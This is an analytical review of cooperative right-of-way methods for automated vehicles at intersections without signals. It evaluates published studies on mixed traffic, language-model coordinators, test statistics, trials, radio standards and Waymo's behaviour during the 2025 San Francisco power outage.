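When a vehicle no longer has reliable information, its simplest fallback is to stop before the conflict area, but it has to decide early enough. At 12 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s, a braking rate of 4 m/s² and a position error of 1 m, B needs 22.6 m to stop. If its turn to cross has not been confirmed by the time it is that far from the area, it should brake. A vehicle that has a confirmed turn and can no longer stop before the area should normally continue, because braking could leave it blocking the area.

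The fallback must also be safe if only some vehicles notice the failure. If B loses contact and stops while A and the others continue with the plan, they must have room to react. Grégoire's condition meets this requirement because it allows any vehicle to brake without the others agreeing to it.

Starting again is harder because the vehicles need a new order. They can follow the rules of a four-way stop, where the first to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the right has priority. Cameras and radar can detect which vehicle stopped first without radio contact. Four vehicles that arrive together still need a tie-break, such as a random delay.

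Capacity falls sharply in this mode. A car that accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² takes about 3.5 s to clear the 7 m area. If the next driver or program takes another second to check that the way is free, one car can cross every 4.5 s, or 800 per hour. If 1,500 vehicles arrive per hour, a ten-minute failure leaves a queue of nearly 120. Operators could reduce the queue by rerouting traffic or by keeping conventional signals as a backup, although keeping them would lose part of the saving from removing signals.

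## When some vehicles do not take part

The methods above assume that vehicles follow the crossing order they receive, at least until their equipment fails, but human drivers receive no such order. Suppose vehicle A is a CAV, vehicle B has a human driver, and both would reach the conflict area at the same time. A program can rank B below A, but B's driver does not know the ranking and has not agreed to it, so A has to act on a prediction of what B's driver will do.

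| A's prediction and action | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| B will go, so A yields | B crosses first | Both wait |
| B will yield, so A goes | Conflict | A crosses first |

A wrong prediction leads to a conflict or a standstill, and the risk grows with the number of encounters. If each prediction is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a group with four encounters has at least one error 34% of the time.

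Actual predictors can do worse. *SIGN-MAPPO* includes one that estimates whether a driver is about to enter the conflict area. The driver entered the area in 162 of the 820 short samples of simulated driving used to test it. The published accuracy figures imply that the predictor missed 18 of these entries and raised about 173 false alarms in the other 658 samples. A missed entry can cause a conflict, and a false alarm can make a CAV wait unnecessarily.

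A scheme that needs every vehicle to take part also brings little benefit until almost all of them do. If eight vehicles meet at random, the chance that all are CAVs is only 6% when CAVs make up 70% of traffic, and 43% when they make up 90%.

### Recognising the driver's intention first

One remedy is to fit the passing order around what the drivers want to do. In *Recognize then Resolve*, from January 2025, Fang and colleagues do this in three steps:

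1. A classifier predicts whether each driver intends to go first or yield. The researchers trained it on 901 encounters between automated and human-driven vehicles in a public dataset.
2. CAVs drive individually until an encounter starts to go wrong. The signs are that the expected order keeps changing, that both vehicles' arrival times are getting later, or that both would arrive within 3 s.
3. A Monte Carlo tree search then looks for an order with little delay, with a penalty for any order that contradicts a driver's predicted intention.

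Besides arrival times, the classifier uses the acceleration at which one vehicle would arrive at the same moment as the other:

*a* = 2(*d* − *vT*)/*T*²,

where *d* and *v* are the vehicle's distance and speed, and *T* is the other vehicle's arrival time. If B is 20 m away at 8 m/s and A is due in 3 s, *a* is −0.9 m/s². B's driver would have to brake that hard just to arrive together with A, and harder still to let A through, so the driver will probably go first.

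The researchers ran 100 simulations at each penetration rate. A run succeeded if every vehicle left within 30 s without a collision.

| Method | 30% CAVs | 50% CAVs | 70% CAVs | 100% CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize then Resolve | 89% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Cooperative game | 76% | 87% | 87% | 94% |
| Depth-first tree search | 72% | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| First come, first served | 70% | 64% | 71% | 100% |

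First come, first served and the depth-first search perform barely better at 70% CAVs than at 30%, but succeed every time at 100%. The cooperative game improves at a lower share of CAVs, but it treats every driver as cooperative even though some are not.

Searching for an order only when an encounter goes wrong, rather than all the time, lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point on average and halved the computing time at full penetration. In one example from a real road, the program detected danger about 0.6 s before the CAV's safety driver took over and braked. This is encouraging, but a single case does not show how often the program would raise a false alarm.

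### Updating a model of each driver

A driver's intention can also change during the encounter. *A Game-Theoretic Framework of Interaction and Cooperative Driving for CAVs* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how much each driver cares about safety, efficiency and comfort, and keeps updating the estimate with a procedure called a twin game. The adaptive potential game of Fang and colleagues updates drivers' preferences for the same reason.

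The CAVs then act together as the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which the leader moves first and the followers respond. The program searches for the joint action that is best for the CAVs, assuming each driver will respond in their own best interest. Hard constraints rule out actions that break the safety limits.

Cui and colleagues report a success rate 35–55% higher than with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Average speed was 0.1–0.6 m/s higher across all vehicles, and 0.7–1.7 m/s higher for CAVs, than with methods that enforce strict safety guarantees. Human drivers must have gained less than the average, and some may have lost speed. This gap probably arises because the objective counts only the CAVs' rewards, and it makes the scheme harder to defend as fair.

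The leader's assumption is also risky. In the go-or-yield game, B's best response to A going is to yield, so a leader will always claim the right of way. If B's driver does not yield as predicted, both vehicles go. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (2025) provides some evidence of this risk. In mixed traffic, its Stackelberg and Nash methods had collision rates of 33% and 29%. They were baselines for another method, so careful tuning might have improved them.

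The method that Cui, Fang and colleagues present in *A Game-based Framework for Cooperative Driving at Mixed Un-signalized Intersections* should be less prone to this problem because it corrects its estimates. They also tested it with three people with different driving styles, who each drove a simulated car among three CAVs. The test shows that the system runs with human drivers, but three people are too few to show that it works with most drivers.

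### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning does not need an explicit model of the driver, but a program that starts with no knowledge has to learn from many simulated collisions. *Cooperative Decision-Making for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections* reduces this problem by giving the program some knowledge in advance. The program learns which nearby vehicles matter most to each CAV and uses this to derive the game-based hierarchy for its safety check. The method was safer, more efficient and more comfortable than conventional reinforcement learning in simulations with different types of driver.

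*SIGN-MAPPO* also combines learning with a separate check. Every 0.1 s, the CAV at the front of each lane chooses whether to stop or go and tells the other CAVs. A local program then checks the choice against priorities and conflicts, and can change it. Even late in training, the program changed 20–25% of the choices.

The main test had 90 vehicles per run, half of them CAVs, with equal numbers of hesitant, normal and aggressive drivers.

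| Method | Vehicles that got through | Vehicles in a collision | Average crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGN-MAPPO | 97.5% | 0.10% | 35.3 |
| Earlier learned controller for mixed traffic | 92.6% | 0% | 52.9 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 100% | 0.20% | 97.5 |
| First come, first served | 92.3% | 1.17% | 58.2 |
| Every CAV goes | 70.0% | 6.56% | 30.4 |

The crossing times exclude vehicles that never got through, so the last row looks better than it is. Of the 4,050 vehicles, 0.10% is about four, or two collisions. The top three methods are therefore too close to rank by safety, but SIGN-MAPPO is clearly quicker than the other two.

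When the researchers removed the messages about intentions between CAVs, the share of vehicles in a collision rose to 1.22%. In a separate test with mostly hesitant drivers, removing the predictions about human drivers had a smaller effect, raising the share from 0.09% to 0.34%. Much of the benefit in mixed traffic may therefore come from CAVs coordinating with each other, so they at least do not add conflicts of their own.

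### Language models as negotiators and arbiters

A large language model, a program trained on text that can answer questions in ordinary language, could account for factors that are hard to express in a formula, such as courtesy or a passenger's reason for hurrying. In *CoLMDriver* (2025), vehicles negotiate in natural language. In practice, a language model may answer too late or give a wrong answer.

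*Towards Interactive and Learnable Cooperative Driving Automation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as a conflict coordinator to suggest which vehicle in each conflicting pair should go first, based on traffic rules and the difference in arrival times. A check then removes actions that would endanger vehicles in the same lane, in the next lane or on a crossing path. From the remaining actions, each CAV's own language model chooses whether to slow down, cruise, speed up or change lane. Ordinary formulas convert the chosen action into motion.

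The coordinator raised the success rate at an intersection from 15% to 78%, which is a large effect. However, the 20 runs that the researchers describe could not produce a rate of 78%, because each run counts for 5%. In a comparison with other methods, the full system succeeded in 90% of runs and a depth-first tree search in 85%, a difference of one run. The study therefore shows that the vehicles need a coordinator, but not that a language model coordinates them better than a search.

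*LIDSA*, from May 2026, uses the language model to decide whether each approach should go, yield or share the intersection at reduced speed. The model took 1.6–1.7 s on average to respond, and 95% of responses came within 3 s. That would be too slow for a vehicle close to the intersection, so the program queries the model when vehicles are 400 m away and applies the decision from 200 m, which leaves about 14 s for the response. It also reuses earlier decisions in similar situations. In an hour of medium traffic, it queried the model for only 19 of about 1,600 decisions.

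Fixed formulas convert the decisions into speeds, and a separate monitor watches for collisions. These checks have weaknesses:

- If two vehicles on conflicting paths occupy the same tile, the monitor slows the later one to 2 m/s. A car travelling at 13.9 m/s needs about 21 m to slow down that much when braking at 4.5 m/s², and the conflict zone is only 12 m wide.
- If the model does not answer within 30 s, the program tells every nearby approach to go. This never happened in the tests, but stopping would be a safer default.
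- The formula for yielding allows an extra safety buffer, which the researchers set to zero.

LIDSA's results table covers delay, queues and fuel, but not collisions. In medium traffic, its average delay was 22 s, compared with 87 s for a reservation scheme. It is doubtful that the language model caused the shorter delay, because it follows a fixed list of priorities, starting with emergency vehicles, and an ordinary program could apply the same list instantly. All the vehicles in the tests declare their intentions, so the results do not show how LIDSA would handle human drivers who do not.

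In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (April 2026), Dong, Li and colleagues tested a CAV turning left across the path of a car that a person drove in a simulator. The language model took 3.88 s on average to respond to a structured description and 6.59 s to respond to raw measurements. At 10 m/s, the CAV would travel 39 m in 3.88 s, which is almost the full 40 m from its starting point to the centre of the intersection. The researchers describe the system as a proof of concept.

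To limit the effect of mistakes, the program ignores any reading of another driver's intention with confidence below 0.7, and it can ask the passenger to confirm a decision. The threshold does not help when the model is confident and wrong, and asking the passenger takes time.

The conflict between the two cars was about 35% shorter than with a simple car-following program at medium and high speeds, and about 10% shorter than with a game-theoretic one. However, the CAV also showed its intentions on an external display, which the other two programs apparently did not use. The display, which does not need a language model, may explain some of the improvement.

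These studies used small models that newer ones have since surpassed. A newer model may make better decisions, but it would still need an independent check fast enough to stop the car in time.

### What changes with the share of automated vehicles

More CAVs usually help, but results differ on how much they help and at what share of traffic. With *SIGN-MAPPO*, raising the share of CAVs from 25% to 75% cut average crossing time from 23.7 to 18.2 s. The proportion of vehicles that collided rose from 0% to 0.27%, though this may be due to chance. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts*, safety violations rose to 3.7% when 43% of the vehicles were CAVs, then settled at about 3.2%.

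*Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) reports the largest reduction in delay, 13.3%, at 20% CAVs. At 100%, delay was about the same as with no CAVs. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 997 s at 80% CAVs. Over 20 runs, this gives the average a standard error of roughly 220 s, about half the size of the best improvement. The apparent loss of benefit above 20% may therefore be partly noise.

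The effect on a whole road network can be much larger. In *Analysis of gridlock risks in mixed traffic flow*, Li (2026) simulated a city network with more traffic than it could handle. As the share of CAVs rose from 0 to 100%, the probability of gridlock fell from 0.93 to 0.17, and the median time before gridlock began rose from 59 to 79 minutes. The probability fell most sharply between 60% and 80% CAVs, and little further above 80%.

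This pattern is very different from the one for reservation methods, which needed every vehicle to be a CAV. A likely reason is that CAVs can improve traffic flow without an agreed passing order, for instance by driving more steadily. According to Garg (2024), in *Exploiting Connected Autonomous Vehicles to Improve Mixed Traffic Safety and Efficiency*, human drivers' slow reactions and perception errors cause stop-and-go waves, which make traffic slower and less safe. Li's result is therefore encouraging for automated driving in general, but weak evidence for any particular way of assigning right of way. The choice of network also matters, since the probability of gridlock with no CAVs was only 0.57 in a simplified network without local streets.

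*Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023) explains that in fully connected traffic, a CAV that receives data from several vehicles ahead can follow more closely without loss of safety. Human-driven vehicles interrupt this data. If half the vehicles are CAVs, the chance that the next three ahead are all CAVs is 12.5%. Without the data, keeping the short distance is less safe, and dropping back loses some of the gain in capacity.

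### How a simulated driver can reverse a ranking

Almost all of these results depend on a program that simulates the human driver. The go-or-yield game shows how much that program can affect the results. The table gives the total cost for both vehicles under two methods, one that always sends the CAV first and one that always makes it yield.

| Simulated driver | CAV always goes | CAV always yields |
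|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | 3 | 10 |
| Never gives way | 200 | 3 |

If all drivers give way, the assertive method is better. If a share *s* of them never do, the assertive method's average loss is 3 + 197*s*, and the cautious method's is 10 − 7*s*. The cautious method is therefore better when *s* is above 3.4%, so a researcher who leaves out the least cooperative 4% of drivers could recommend the wrong method.

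The choice of driver model may also have affected which method did better in published studies. In *Recognize then Resolve*, Fang and colleagues found that the cooperative game beat the depth-first search by 87% to 74% when half the vehicles were CAVs. A table in their language-model study has the search ahead by 85% to 55%. *Recognize then Resolve* simulated drivers of different temperaments who respond to other vehicles through a game. The language-model study used standard car-following and lane-changing models, in which a driver mainly reacts to vehicles in the same lane or the next one. There are other possible explanations, since the versions of the methods may also differ, and the text of the language-model study gives the cooperative game 85% instead of the 55% in the table.

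*SIGN-MAPPO* provides a more direct test, because the CAVs' program stayed the same while the drivers changed. In heavy traffic, 0.10% of vehicles were in a collision. This rose to 8.42% when 70% of the drivers were aggressive and some made abrupt moves, such as suddenly accelerating or starting and then braking. That rate is higher than the 6.56% in the main test when every CAV was simply told to go. Aggressive drivers alone, in lighter traffic, raised the rate only to 0.36%, so the abrupt moves were probably the main cause, since a prediction based on the last few seconds does little to anticipate them.

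Researchers often build and test a method with the same types of driver. For example, the simulated drivers in *Recognize then Resolve* come from the same three groups as in the Shanghai data. Good results then show that the method works if real drivers behave as the researchers assume.

### What happens at real intersections

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers real encounters in data from Waymo and Lyft, two companies that tested automated cars on US roads. The researchers found 1,185 crossing conflicts and 1,424 merging conflicts at intersections with a stop sign on every approach. The automated cars did not agree on a passing order with other vehicles by radio, so the data show how automated and human drivers behave without cooperation.

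The table gives averages for crossing conflicts. Required braking is the hardest braking the second vehicle would have needed to stop before the conflict point while the first was still approaching it.

| First vehicle, then second | PET, Waymo data (s) | PET, Lyft data (s) | Required braking, Waymo data (m/s²) | Required braking, Lyft data (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 4.08 | 4.68 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
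| Automated, human | 3.83 | 3.85 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Human, automated | 5.33 | 7.35 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

When automated cars went second, they left longer gaps than human drivers did, especially Lyft's cars. Human drivers needed to brake harder when an automated car went first. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that drivers were unsure whether the automated car would go or yield, and warn that cautious driving could be dangerous. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is modest, because even the highest average deceleration, 0.88 m/s², is gentle braking, and the data contain no crashes.

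The difference between the companies matters more for cooperative schemes. Lyft's cars drove more cautiously, and drivers more often went ahead of them even when the Lyft car was on course to arrive first. Waymo's cars drove more like people, and drivers took advantage of them less. This supports the concern that a CAV that always gives way to pushy drivers will meet more of them. It also means a single model of how people respond to "automated vehicles" may be wrong for both companies.

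The gaps are longer than those in most simulations. People left about 4 s on average and Lyft's cars left more than 7 s, while the earlier examples with CAVs used 2 s. Part of the advantage of CAVs in simulations comes from these shorter gaps, but human drivers might be alarmed if a CAV crossed that closely in front of them.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

Most of these models contain only vehicles. SIGN-MAPPO, for example, has no pedestrians or cyclists. Dong and colleagues include pedestrians in their description of a scene and suggest that the car could adjust its wording for someone who seems hesitant, but they tested only encounters between cars.

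Leaving pedestrians out makes the coordination problem much easier. A person walking at 1.2 m/s takes 5.8 s to cross a 7 m road, while vehicle A clears the conflict area in 1 s. If CAVs pass every 1.5 s, no gap is long enough to walk through. Pedestrians at a signalised intersection can wait for the signal to change, but without signals the coordinator would have to create gaps for them. If it keeps the road clear for 8 s once a minute, vehicles lose 13% of the crossing time on that road. Letting pedestrians cross in groups reduces this loss but makes some of them wait longer, as batching does for vehicles.

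The objective needs to change as well. A program that minimises the total delay of vehicles gives a waiting pedestrian no weight, so its system optimum may never let pedestrians cross. Counting people's delay instead of vehicles' delay would correct this, and a cap on waiting time would guarantee pedestrians a turn.

Cyclists also do not fit the usual assumptions, because they may leave the fixed path of a traffic stream and they clear the conflict area more slowly than cars. A cyclist who starts from rest at 1 m/s² needs about 4 s to clear a 7 m area, so a 2 s safety gap that begins when a car would have left the area is not enough.

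CAVs have to detect pedestrians and cyclists with their own sensors and be able to stop for them. A phone or a device on a bicycle could send its position to the coordinator, but some people will carry no device, and a phone's position can be wrong by several metres, enough to place someone on the pavement when they are in the road. A pedestrian who sees "Please go ahead" on a car's display may also think the whole road is clear, when the message applies only to that car. Before a CAV shows such a message, the coordinator should make sure that the CAVs in the other lanes will stop too, although it cannot ensure that human drivers will.

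## Testing a scheme before it is used

Most results so far come from simulation, where researchers can run the same traffic repeatedly and without risk to anyone. A road authority deciding whether to allow a scheme also needs evidence from later stages of testing, because each stage exposes problems that the earlier ones miss.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Delay, capacity and fairness over many hours, with identical arrivals for every method | Anything the researchers did not model |
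| Hardware in the loop | Whether the real control computer keeps up, and whether its software connects properly to the vehicle | How people react |
| Scaled vehicles | Whether sensing, radio and control work together for long periods | The braking distances of full-size vehicles |
| Closed track | Real braking, radio reception and position errors | Heavy traffic, and people who know nothing about the test |
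| Public road | How ordinary road users respond, and unexpected combinations of events | A controlled comparison, because traffic differs from day to day |

### What to check in a simulation

A simulation study is much more convincing if it passes these checks:

- It compares the scheme with a well-tuned traffic signal and a good search method, as well as with first come, first served. Suppose a new scheme has an average delay of 12 s. That is 60% better than a first come, first served rule at 30 s, but only 20% better than a signal at 15 s, and slightly worse than a search at 11 s.
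- Every method uses the same safety gap. In the earlier example with single vehicles from alternating roads, cutting the gap from 2 s to 1 s raises the flow from 1,200 to 1,800 vehicles per hour without any improvement in the passing order.
- Demand rises until traffic breaks down. At the lowest demand in FHWA's stop-sign simulations, all four classes of cooperation gave free flow, so the differences between them appeared only in heavier traffic.
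- Some runs have one road much busier than the other, since reservations can do worse than signals in that situation.
- Runs last at least an hour, and the researchers repeat them with different random arrivals. If 1,000 vehicles arrive per hour and the intersection can serve 900, the queue grows by only about three vehicles in two minutes. Random variation in arrivals would hide that.
- The results include the delay of every vehicle, even those that never cross. If 95 vehicles wait 5 s and five are stuck for the whole of a ten-minute run, the average is 5 s without the stuck vehicles and 35 s with them.
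- The researchers count post-encroachment times (PETs) below 1 s as well as collisions.

In mixed traffic, they should also test driver models that they did not use to design the scheme.

### How much a test without collisions proves

If each trial has a probability *p* of a collision and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a scheme's true collision rate *p* is 2.95%, the chance of seeing no collisions in 100 trials is 5%. A scheme with no collisions in 100 trials could therefore still have a true rate of up to about 3%, at the usual confidence level of 95%. For a larger number of trials *n*, this upper limit is close to 3/*n*.

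| Trials without a collision | Highest collision rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

Even one collision per million crossings would mean a collision about every six weeks at an intersection that handles 1,000 vehicles an hour, day and night.

Small differences between methods are also weak evidence. If two equally safe methods are tested in 100 trials each and three collisions occur in total, all three will fall on the same method about a quarter of the time, making the other look perfectly safe.

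Short post-encroachment times (PETs) are more common than collisions, so they reveal differences sooner. If 2% of encounters have a PET below 1 s, a test with 1,000 encounters will record about 20 of them. This count can't be converted directly into a collision rate, because a CAV may pass closely on purpose when it knows exactly where the other vehicle is. Counting how often a PET falls below the scheme's own safety gap tests more directly whether the vehicles carried out the plan.

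### Running the program on real hardware

In a typical hardware-in-the-loop test, the control computer that will go into the vehicle runs the program while a simulator supplies the traffic. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, from September 2026, puts the computers on two physical one-tenth-scale cars. The researchers first ran the program in an ordinary simulation, then connected it to a virtual model of the car to find faults such as commands with the wrong sign, and finally drove the scale cars.

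The two cars approach on crossing paths, and each predicts the next 1.5 s to choose an acceleration from a fixed list. They are equal players in the Nash version, while one leads and the other follows in the Stackelberg version.

| Roles | In simulation | On the small cars |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players, equal start | Both stop | Both stop and stay stopped |
| Equal players, one with a head start | They cross in turn | They cross in turn |
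| One leader and one follower, equal start | The leader goes first | The leader goes first |
| Two leaders | One yields, according to the paper | They collide |
| Two followers | Not reported | Both stop |

In the simulated run with two leaders, the centres of the cars came within 2.3 cm of each other, far less than the width of a car of this size. Unless the figure is a misprint, the simulated cars had collided. This casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that two leaders were safe in simulation but unsafe on hardware because of errors in the cars' estimates of position and speed. Checking the simulation for overlapping car bodies would have caught the problem before the hardware test.

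The simulation had no sensing errors, and the paper describes fixed starting conditions, so the 100 trials of each case were probably identical and provided no more evidence than a single trial.

The tests show that both vehicles need to agree on their roles, as they do with any other rank. They also show a failure that a collision count would miss. In one case, the other car approached fast and then braked, giving the waiting car a chance to go, but the Nash and follower versions stayed where they were and only the leader version moved off.

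The slowest decision on the car's computer took 0.76 ms, well within the 10 ms available at 100 decisions per second. Laptop timings would have been a poor guide to how fast the car's computer ran. With one leader and one follower, 95% of decisions on the laptop took no more than 0.0066 ms, while the average on the car's computer was 0.28 ms, about 42 times as long.

The timing result applies only to two vehicles. The Nash version checks every combination of actions, so with five possible actions each, two vehicles have 25 combinations and eight have 390,625. If decision time grew in proportion, the average would rise from 0.04 ms to about 0.6 s.

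### Miniature cars at an intersection in Italy

*A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars*, from June 2026, tests a complete system for longer. Four cars, each 50 cm long, drove round a figure-eight track at up to 1 m/s. Two always went straight on at the crossing, one turned left and one turned right. A laptop acted as the roadside coordinator and communicated with the cars in the 5.9 GHz radio band.

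*A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* describes the negotiation in four steps:

1. A car enters a 2 m stretch before the crossing and proposes the times at which it would use each of the conflict zones on its path.
2. The coordinator compares the proposal with existing reservations, and with the cars ahead on the way in and on the way out.
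3. It replies with the times at which the car may enter and leave each zone.
4. If the proposal fits, the coordinator records it. Otherwise the car proposes a later crossing.

The coordinator can only delay a car, so the negotiation cannot alternate between the same two proposals. Cars negotiate one at a time in order of arrival.

The system ran for more than an hour without a collision and stopped only when the batteries ran out. This is good evidence that positioning, radio and scheduling can work together reliably, but much weaker evidence of safety. Even if the cars made 1,000 independent crossings, the true collision rate could still be 0.3%, and the cars repeated the same four routes.

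Braking is also much easier at this scale. At 4 m/s², a miniature car travelling at 1 m/s stops in 12.5 cm, a quarter of its length. A 5 m car travelling at 10 m/s needs 12.5 m, two and a half times its length. The test is therefore little guide to how much room full-size vehicles would need.

The paper also does not show how the scheme performs in heavy traffic. At 1 m/s, a car has 2 s to complete its negotiation. If seven cars arrived together and negotiated one after another, taking 0.3 s each, the last would finish after 2.1 s, which is too late. The paper does not report delays or compare the scheme with another method.

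The fallback is also largely untested. Cars are meant to return to ordinary priority rules when a negotiation fails, but in the test all four stopped instead. These failures were rare and usually happened because a battery was running down.

### Full-size vehicles on closed tracks

According to the mini-car paper, field trials of cooperative crossing have typically involved two or three vehicles and a single crossing under tightly controlled conditions. The Tongji track test of the adaptive potential game also used at most three real CAVs.

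The 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge in the Netherlands is still one of the most useful trials, because the vehicles came from different teams with their own control programs. Ten teams took part, according to *The Experience of DRIVERTIVE-DRIVERless cooperaTIve VEhicle-Team in the 2016 GCDC*. *Cooperative automated maneuvering at the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge* (Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues, 2017) describes a test at a T-intersection without traffic lights. Two competitors approached on the main road and the organisers' car approached from the side road, timed so that the vehicles would collide if none of them adjusted speed.

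The vehicles formed a virtual platoon, in which each competitor followed the organisers' car as if it were ahead in the same lane. Let *S*_A and *S*_O be the distances from the start of the test zone to the conflict point for competitor A and the organisers' car, and let *s*_A and *s*_O be the distances they have already covered. If A is *L* metres long, the virtual gap is

(*S*_A/*S*_O)*s*_O − *s*_A − *L*.

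Suppose A's path to the conflict point is 60 m long and the organisers' car's is 50 m. If the organisers' car has covered 25 m, it counts as 30 m along A's path. If A has covered 15 m and is 5 m long, the virtual gap is 10 m. An ordinary distance controller can then keep this gap at the required size until A has passed the conflict point.

The event had no safety incidents. All the vehicles had passed an inspection and track tests beforehand, and every driver had to be ready to take over. But the organisers' car always had priority, so the event tested whether vehicles could carry out a passing order, not whether they could choose a good one. Ploeg and colleagues found that some of the vehicles' data logs were missing or inaccurate, and the judges had to supplement them with cameras and expert observers. Anyone planning a trial should check the logs before the vehicles start, since without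 them it may be impossible to measure gaps or explain a near miss.

The teams had an online tool that let them test their real or simulated vehicles together without revealing their programs. A public scheme would need something similar, because competing manufacturers are unlikely to share their software.

In the United States, FHWA's CARMA programme (unrelated to the karma scheme of the same name) tested its stop-sign scheme with real vehicles at its research centre in Virginia. All the track tests used Class D. The vehicles met most of the test requirements, but the brief does not list the ones they missed. The reductions in delay and fuel use come from simulation, so the track tests mainly show that the equipment works, although FHWA concludes that the project proved the benefits of cooperation. For intersections with traffic lights, FHWA also ran simulations first, then tested full-size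 vehicles on tracks.

The next step is still prototype testing. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Small-Scale Industry Prototype Solicitation is LIVE!* (2026) offered up to $5 million in total for projects that build cooperative driving into a carmaker's vehicle and test it with a state or local agency. Proposals were due in September.

*Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (Pons Serra, Codina Bartumeus and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent European trial that included pedestrians and cyclists, sharing their paths through the same messages that the vehicles used to coordinate. On a closed test track, central coordination shortened crossing times compared with vehicles that did not cooperate. In harder cases that required negotiation, the crossing was safe but coordination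 took longer. This is an advance on trials with vehicles alone, though it relies on pedestrians and cyclists sharing their positions.

### Message standards and radio

Vehicles from different manufacturers can negotiate only if they use the same messages. In the 2016 challenge, vehicles could use the available standard messages to report their status or warn of a hazard, but not to make or accept requests. Ploeg and colleagues therefore added their own message, which vehicles sent up to 25 times a second.

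In the United States, SAE International's standard J3186, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), defines messages and procedures that let vehicles share and coordinate manoeuvres directly.

Europe is further behind. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published a preparatory study, *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024). An annex lists five message formats: a joint proposal, three from French, German and EU projects, and SAE's. The standard itself, TS 103 561, was still a draft in January 2025, and *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026) cited that draft in June 2026. Developers are already using the draft messages. For example, *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in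 Scenarios* (2026) applies them to vehicles about to change lanes. The Italian researchers used a general-purpose messaging system instead because the standard was unfinished.

Two vehicles could both comply with the J3186 message standard and still use different rules for deciding who goes first, so an intersection would also need a common method or a coordinator that both accept.

Radio rules also differ between regions. The United States reserves 30 MHz near 5.9 GHz for vehicle communication and chose a cellular-based radio in 2024. China reserved 20 MHz in the same range for cellular-based radio in 2018. Europe also uses the 5.9 GHz range, but many of its vehicles and trials use ITS-G5, a radio derived from Wi-Fi. Japan has an older system at about 760 MHz. FHWA's annual report for 2022 lists current research into whether 30 MHz is enough for safety-critical messages. Mobile networks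 could carry some of the traffic, but SAE International's *Analysis of Network V2X-Based Services and Opportunities for Standardization* (2026) is a high-level report to support future standards, and manufacturers cannot build to it.

Deployment has concentrated on vehicles that receive information from the road. China named 20 pilot cities and city groups for this kind of connection in 2024. *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving* (Chiang, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Nissan, Subaru and Toyota were demonstrating systems that combine vehicle sensors, communication and cloud data. Such systems can warn a car about a hidden vehicle without letting the two negotiate.

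As of late 2026, no public intersection appears to let vehicles negotiate right of way by radio. Systems in which infrastructure directs vehicles are closer to being used on private sites. SAE International's *Automated Vehicle Marshalling System* (2026) covers remote control of vehicles at limited speeds in closed, private areas, using sensors in the infrastructure. A single operator can decide which vehicles enter such a site and keep pedestrians out, which is impossible at a public intersection.

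### Driverless taxis at dark traffic lights

Driverless taxis already cross public intersections without a cooperative scheme when the traffic lights fail. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers at one point. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

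According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the delays added to congestion on some streets. Waymo paused service in the area and directed its cars to pull over. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

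The figure of 7,000 is encouraging, but Waymo does not say how many attempts ended in a long stop. If 1% did, that would be about 70 long stops, enough to cause serious disruption if they happened on busy streets at the same time.

Requests for confirmation can overload a system that works well on an ordinary day. If a support centre can answer 20 requests a minute but receives 30, then after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting, and the next one has to wait five minutes. A test at one dark intersection would not reveal this problem.

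Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that automated vehicles generally stop when they are unsure. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. That seems reasonable, because an earthquake could cut power, damage roads and overload communications at once.

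The 7,000 crossings are evidence of how well single vehicles follow a traffic rule. Neither they nor the stalled cars are evidence of how well vehicles negotiate, because Waymo does not mention any agreement with other road users about who should go first in its account. The stalled cars do show that a cooperative scheme needs a test in which many intersections fail together, since a power cut could disable every roadside coordinator in a district and force all the vehicles there into their fallback at once.

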